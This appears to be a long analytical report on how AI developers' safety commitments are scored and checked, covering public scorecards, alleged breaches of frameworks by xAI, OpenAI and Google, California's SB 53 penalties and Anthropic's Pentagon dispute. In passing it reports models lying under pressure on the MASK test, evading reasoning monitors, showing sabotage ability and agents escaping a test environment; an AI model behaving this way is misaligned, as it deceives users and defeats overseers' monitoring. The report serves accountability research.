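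### What competitors' conduct excuses at other companies

In December 2025 METR listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose frameworks had conditions for halting both release and development. Meta put this most bluntly, writing that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The value of such a promise depends partly on how the company treats dangerous models that others have already released.

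Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's exception is easier to check because the company would have to announce its use. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, so it's worth checking whether the new text keeps those conditions.

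A company can also allow for competitors in how it defines a threshold, which is easier to miss than an explicit exception. Meta counts only what a model would "uniquely enable". If a rival released a model that gave the same help with a biological weapon, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique, and Meta could place it below the threshold without invoking any exception.

Other developers compare their models with a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's reckless release cannot make a company's model look safer, though an explicit exception may still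 let the company proceed.

The promise to halt that companies made in Seoul has no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own threshold for halting, so it can take competitors into account when setting that threshold and still claim to have kept the promise.

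## Scorecards built from public disclosures

Comparing a dozen companies' commitments clause by clause is unwieldy, so several research groups have used the public record to score companies. They must decide which practices to count, what evidence to accept and how much weight to give each item. These decisions can greatly change a company's ranking even if its conduct stays the same.

### How public documents become a grade

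Graders begin with a list of indicators, which are specific practices such as paying outsiders who find flaws. They look for evidence of each practice, score the company on it, and combine the scores, usually as a weighted average.

Suppose a grader scores Halden, the invented developer, on four indicators: publishing test results, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, letting outsiders review its tests, and protecting its model weights. Halden publishes results and pays rewards. It has no outside review, and its documents don't mention how it protects its weights. If all four indicators count equally, Halden scores 50%. A grader who counts weight security three times as heavily as each other indicator would give it 33%. One who leaves weight security out, because outsiders can't assess it, would give it 67%.

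Graders of AI companies disagree about how to score what companies don't disclose. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they found no public documents about its weight security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doesn't score spending on this kind of security, because companies rarely disclose it.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each of which quotes the text of the commitments. They used documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

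The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit only the 17% figure. The companies averaged 34% on rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues gave full credit to the many companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Each of these companies got four points for this, as many as Apple earned on the entire rubric. Yet companies that largely don't develop models, and so have few weights to protect, got zeros for weight security. The paper criticises the White House for giving the same commitments to such different businesses, but its own scores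 have the same problem.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. This difference doesn't show that signing improved anyone's conduct, because nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the early signatories included most of the largest developers, which may have done much of this work anyway.

### What a zero means

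A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may have broken it, kept it without saying so, or described its work on a page that it later deleted or that the researchers missed. Salesforce got no credit for its bug bounty programme because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

A company may stay silent for security reasons, or because it isn't allowed to publish what it has told a government. But at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

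A company's silence about a safety practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that follow it usually say so. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so companies have little reason to keep one secret. Suppose 50 of 100 companies offer a reward and 5% of those keep it secret. Of the roughly 52 companies that publish nothing about rewards, two or three offer one, or about 5%. Now suppose 50 of the 100 have a programme to catch insiders who steal weights, and 80% of those keep it secret. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 have a programme, or 44%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the eight companies' zeros for rewards are stronger evidence of a missing practice than the eleven companies' zeros for weight security.

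Chinese developers are far more likely to disclose nothing about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested those models privately, and Chinese regulation relies less on voluntary public documentation than American practice does. The lack of disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it would be from a company that had promised to publish its results, though it leaves customers equally uninformed.

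The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that inspired Wang and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by measuring disclosure itself. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's abilities and risks, and its distribution and effects on society. Readers can therefore interpret a low score without guessing about hidden conduct, but a high score is poor evidence that a model is safe.

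### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, was still the latest edition on its website in early December. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

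Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered company documents, news reports and results from outside safety tests up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts on AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Nobody told them how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged those six grades. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

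| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The letter grades and rankings exaggerate some changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, crossing the boundary at 2.3. Between the two editions, the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Either the new reviewer or the new indicators could easily account for such a small change. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the scores of the companies around it fell.

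xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way, though part of it may reflect silence. The company had answered the survey before but didn't this time. Nearly half of the questions concern whistleblowing, which counts towards governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing. These were the two domains in which xAI's grade fell furthest. The reviewers also had substantive complaints, including tests with "gaping holes" and reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

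The survey revealed some facts that the companies' documents had not made clear. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute criticised it for this. OpenAI still ranked first in risk assessment, so its candour may have done it little harm, but a company reading the report could conclude that leaving the question blank was safer.

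The institute cannot verify what companies report and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation of the index. A developer that exaggerates its testing can therefore get the same grade as one that did the testing it reported. The institute also acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, that it may undervalue a good safety culture, and that safety tests miss many of the harms people suffer.

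Testing models directly avoids having to trust the companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A company can't improve its score by misreporting what it did, but the results don't show who could stop a release or how well the company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute also uses outside tests in its current harms domain, though one of its reviewers regarded passing them as "basic functionality".

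Another objection concerns the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views also affect the choice of indicators. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully. Readers who disagree with the institute's priorities can use the domain grades and ignore the overall grade.

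Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about indicators that reward control over how customers modify a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul, which a developer of open models can write as easily as any other developer.

### Grading the frameworks alone

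In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on their text alone, without considering system cards or research papers. They did the work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also publishes ratings of AI companies' risk management, so the paper and the ratings are not independent of each other.

Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

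Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve got zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already written down. But even this composite framework would score only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, so the whole industry lacks good provisions to copy in that area.

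SaferAI's July 2025 ratings also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and gave almost the same results, with Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, but those also counted system cards and published research, so the decline may reflect the narrower evidence. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

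### Why the order changes

| Scorecard | What it grades | Evidence | Highest scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct under the White House commitments | Company documents to December 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80% | Apple 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of safety frameworks | Frameworks only, including Anthropic's policy of May 2025 | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% | Cohere 8% |
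| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six domains | Documents, news, safety tests and a survey to June 2026 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C | Mistral F |

OpenAI's 83% and 33% are compatible because the graders set very different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation. Stelling and colleagues used a standard they call aspirational and don't expect any developer to meet yet.

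In the scoring of the White House commitments, OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator out of 30. The rubric gave no points for letting staff report dangers safely, having someone in charge of risk, or supporting regulation. The later scorecards count some of these, and Anthropic does well on them. In Stelling and colleagues' results, OpenAI was ahead on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic was ahead on treating and governing them. Anthropic's lead in governance, 49% to 35%, put it first overall. Without governance, OpenAI would have averaged about 33% and Anthropic 29%.

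In the Future of Life Institute's index, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was again widest on governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. Anthropic also did better on information sharing, partly because it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. Reviewers marked OpenAI down for opposing SB 53. Wang and colleagues had no reason to count that opposition, because none of the White House commitments was about lobbying.

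The two scorecards also rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. Meta is one percentage point ahead in Stelling and colleagues' grading because its framework describes threats more explicitly and commits to more monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind is well ahead in the institute's index, which also counts its research, outside testing and watermarks.

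The order of the companies depends less on when they were graded than one might expect. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy before the company withdrew its pause commitment, and the institute's reviewers graded it afterwards. The reviewers condemned the withdrawal, but Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B-. They credited the policy's detailed thresholds, the officer in charge of carrying it out and its provisions for outside review. Someone who followed only the grades would have thought Anthropic's commitments had become stronger and missed the loss of the one that mattered most to many critics.

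### How far the graders agree

In the study by Wang and colleagues, two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The team calls this substantial agreement, but on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 decisions, about seven per company, by discussion. Settling them differently could easily have reversed OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, but not its 21-point lead over Apple.

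The other scorecards don't report a comparable figure. Stelling and colleagues had two researchers do the initial scoring and two more check it, and they published a quotation and reasons for each of their 780 marks, so a sceptic can regrade any company. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a C could mean that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre, or that some gave it a B and others a D. Its report mentions one disagreement, over companies with no public record on whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation.

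Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence than it looks. All three rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, but two of the scorecards are not fully independent. The institute's own reviewers graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI had misread a clause, the mistake could have affected both results.

### Rewards for publishing and for writing to the rubric

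Every scorecard that relies on public documents favours companies that publish a lot. A developer with strict but unpublished procedures can score below one with lax procedures and a long policy. Stelling and colleagues accept this but argue that companies should publicly document the practices the scorecard's criteria cover, because a framework is meant to let others hold the company to account. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that made prominent public promises can fairly be judged on public evidence. Both arguments justify marking a company down for secrecy, but they don't make its score a good estimate of how safely it operates.

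Grading promises brings the opposite risk of crediting a company for things it never does. xAI's framework promised to share test results, and Stelling and colleagues graded that promise as written even though they knew xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. They also check only that a framework contains a process, so a company can score well with capability thresholds that are far too high. In its risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute tries to limit the problem by counting only tests that companies have carried out, but it usually has to rely on the companies' own reports of them.

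Once a rubric is public, companies can write their frameworks to match it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 came third of the twelve companies, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and second on governance. Expert advice may have given G42 better rules, or it may have shown the company which sentences earn points, and the score doesn't show which. Any other company could score nearly three times the median by copying its competitors' best clauses, without changing what its engineers do.

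The graders partly aim to spread good practice, so they want companies to respond. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more of them now took part. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered for the first time in the winter edition. Five also answered in the summer, so participation has not grown since. None of this shows that a grade led any company to make its models safer.

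Stelling and colleagues have a stronger reply where the law makes a framework enforceable, because a company that copies an ambitious clause to gain points then risks a fine for ignoring it. That reply holds only if graders score the document that the law covers. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the highest score in their ranking went to a voluntary policy.

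## Checking model releases against a company's own rules

A company can earn credit on a scorecard for a promise it later breaks. A more direct check is to compare one of the company's rules with what it published about a release the rule covers. The Midas Project does this through Watchtower, an online tracker that lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The Midas Project raised all four cases below. It also argues for stricter rules, so its readings need checking against the frameworks and system cards themselves, which don't always fully support them.

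Companies revise their frameworks often, so a release should be compared with the version in force on the release date. The facts should come from the company's own documents wherever possible, since it can hardly dispute those. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, promises to repeat its hacking tests after any substantial further training. Its system card for a June release reports tests from April and mentions more training in May. An outsider would have good reason to suspect a breach, but Halden could easily reply that the May training wasn't substantial.

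### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case is the easiest to judge because the rule contains a number. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test puts a question to a model neutrally and also under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique written soon afterwards, includes a discussion of one test item, in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer contradicts the one it gives when asked plainly, the answer counts as a lie.

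Six days later xAI published a model card, its name for a system card, for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But the framework had no exception for programming models, and xAI also wrote in the card that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher describes xAI's explanation as a claim that the limit didn't apply, which goes a little further than what xAI wrote.

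xAI therefore broke its rule, and anyone can confirm this from two of its own documents without relying on the Midas Project. It did not break SB 53, which took effect four months later.

The breach is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that even a pass would have shown little, because a model may recognise it is being tested, and because MASK measures whether a model will mislead people on request, not whether it has aims of its own. A model that lies less than half the time also isn't necessarily honest most of the time, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and gave evasive or other answers in the rest.

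Some later models scored just under the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI had not specified which mode the limit applied to. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking.

xAI kept the limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote at the end of December to comply with SB 53, so from January a breach could have led to a fine. Six months later the company replaced that text. In the version in effect since 30 June 2026, the section on loss of control refers to "a set of benchmarks" without giving a pass mark, and xAI makes its final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. A release like Grok Code Fast 1 would be much harder to fault under this version.

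### OpenAI's safeguards for a model that is good at hacking

OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

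The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the protections OpenAI added against misuse by customers: training to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring of conversations, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. The dispute is about protection against the model itself, especially while OpenAI's own staff are using it. The company was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not prevent harm in the way a formal report on safeguards for internal use would require.

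In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI explained why it had gone ahead. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High model needed these safeguards internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

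Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that the blogger thezvi and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule needed clarifying, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its reasoning was inconsistent. The company rated the model High for hacking without definitive proof, because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no robust test and had relied on substitutes, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed much stronger evidence to leave the safeguards out.

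The system card's evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of its ability to plan multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly, though it was better at sabotage than any model Apollo had tested before.

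OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune changed its headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, safety experts again questioned whether the company had complied with the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

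### Google's update to Deep Think

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company assesses the risks of each new frontier model at its first release. It assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google uses its own tests to decide whether a version meets that description, and it need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate".

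On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult scientific and technical problems, and published no safety results with the update. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the rise was smaller, from 37.5% to 48.4%.

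When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Deep Think was a way of running that newer model. Google's corrected position was that the framework hadn't required new tests, but that the company had run some anyway and would share them.

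Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, under the framework. The model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the company's name for capability thresholds, but it crossed the early warning level for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think performed considerably worse at hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of running it.

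A score that more than doubled seems like a material increase, so Google's claim that the framework required nothing is unconvincing. The evidence that Google broke the rule is weaker. The clause requires Google to assess the model but does not mention publishing the result, and Google had done both by the end of February. The model card doesn't show whether Google finished the tests before customers got access on 12 February.

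Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google when people still thought Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computing power behind each answer. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough could have got similar results from Gemini 3 Pro, which would mean the update added little danger. He thought companies should therefore test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per question. thezvi replied that if outsiders could already build an equally good system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way when it first came out, and if they couldn't, the new system needed its own tests.

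### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI now uses it to comply with SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The company identifies four kinds of risk in the document: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

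Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year. They write that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a tier from one to three for each of the four risks, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the system cards mentioned a tier.

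The framework is looser than this account suggests. OpenAI defines three tiers for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch, but does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. It also does not list separate safeguards for each tier, so readers could not have learned from a published tier which protections OpenAI had committed to.

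Readers can work out much of the missing information for hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, whose High and Critical levels closely match the second and third tiers. It rated Astra Critical for hacking, which corresponds to the third tier.

Omitting loss of control is more serious because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. A model reaches the second tier if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors when testers instructed them to, though Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI published this evidence relevant to the tier but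 didn't give the rating or explain its omission.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. This reply doesn't address the missing tiers. The allegation has some force, since the system card doesn't include an assessment of loss of control or details of one. But it depends on inferring a duty to publish tiers from a text that doesn't state one, and is much weaker than the case against xAI.

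The second framework may also affect disputes like the one in February. Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, but OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law. That framework doesn't include the rule about safeguards for High models. OpenAI may therefore have moved that promise outside what the law covers, much as Anthropic did by keeping its detailed policy separate from its legal one.

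### Why this test is sharp and where it fails

A company cannot easily dismiss a finding that it broke its own rule. The company chose the standard and supplied the facts, so the result doesn't depend on how a grader weights different practices or on anyone's view of how dangerous AI is. The check also provides some of the scrutiny that a public promise needs to be credible.

Of the four cases, only xAI's had a clear answer. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what one rule meant, and no independent body existed to settle it before the release. OpenAI was the first to interpret the rule and was selling the model while others argued about the rule's meaning. California's attorney general can act only after a release, and no official finding on any of the four cases is publicly known.

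Other rules, such as those in Anthropic's legal framework, are so vague that hardly any release could break them. This gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague. xAI was caught because it had committed to a specific number, while a company that had promised only to use appropriate benchmarks would not have broken its promise by doing the same thing. Readers who count violations without looking at the rules will tend to think worst of the companies that made the most precise promises.

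Many rules also concern matters that outsiders can't see. In August 2025, xAI set a second limit, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company didn't report whether Grok Code Fast 1 met that limit. xAI also wrote that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, which nobody outside the company can check. Rules on internal use are equally hard to check, and OpenAI's critics could challenge the company in February mainly because it had described the gaps in its own monitoring.

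Four cases cannot show how often companies break their rules, because a tracker of violations leaves out the releases that complied and any breaches that left no evidence in public documents.

### What a fine of $1 million deters

SB 53 was supposed to give these rules some force, but the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a large developer earns very quickly. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026. At that rate, it earned $1 million roughly every 26 minutes, and its revenue has probably grown since. Even a developer with $500 million a year, the lowest revenue at which this part of the law applies, would earn $1 million in less than 18 hours.

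Suppose Halden has revenue of $20 billion a year and needs one more week to finish a safeguard that its framework requires. If the delay costs it 1% of that week's revenue, it loses about $3.8 million. If it releases the model on time and estimates a one-in-five chance that the state will prove a violation, its expected fine is at most $200,000, so the fine alone is too small to make waiting worthwhile.

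The total could be higher if the state counted several violations. Three releases without required assessments might cost $3 million, and Nolan writes that penalties could run into the millions depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. An official finding could also hurt a company more than the fine, because customers and investors would have stronger evidence than a watchdog's allegation.

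Obeying the law is also easy, because a company can rewrite its own framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that this low bar made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". A company that wanted to avoid a burdensome rule could have changed it, so one that breaks a rule still on its website has probably not been checking its releases against the text. OpenAI's statement that it had only recently noticed the ambiguity fits that explanation.

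### Making the law's checks work

In their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Besides stronger evaluators, they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

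If the state required measurable limits, a company could not escape scrutiny by replacing a number with a general reference to benchmarks, as xAI did. Stronger evaluators would help where the wording is clear but the facts are hidden. An inspector with access to Google's test records could quickly establish whether the company had assessed Deep Think before launch. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want this kind of assurance before they allow a model's release, whereas the four disputes here all began after the models were on sale.

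After finishing their work on the study, three contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another writer, works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, and points to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets". In these markets, the government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking them. No such market exists for AI, though an institute called AVERI has begun to build methods for independent verification.

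In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress followed that advice, American companies could again break their own safety frameworks without facing even a $1 million fine.

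## What companies did when a commitment became expensive

A $1 million fine cannot hold a large developer to a promise that costs hundreds of millions to keep. Outsiders can learn more from cases where keeping such a promise became expensive. These are natural experiments, meaning tests that researchers did not arrange. They have no control group, so an observer has to ask what the company promised, what keeping the promise cost, what the company did, and which motive other than safety would best explain it.

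### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

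On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would cut it off from every federal agency and label it a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company.

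The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about half a percent of the nearly $20 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning that spring. The government's other measures threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told the court that they could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

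Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused the Pentagon's request. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that a Pentagon spokesman had already repeated the threat in public. That makes the refusal better evidence than the company's 2022 delay of Claude, when nobody recorded what it expected to lose. Anthropic may still have expected milder consequences than it faced. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it, and a company could reasonably have thought one of those threats was a bluff.

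Publicity is the most plausible motive other than safety. In April a federal appeals court in Washington noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially by refusing. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the order, which quotes Amodei telling employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)". The order also cites an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that the lost $200 million might be excellent marketing.

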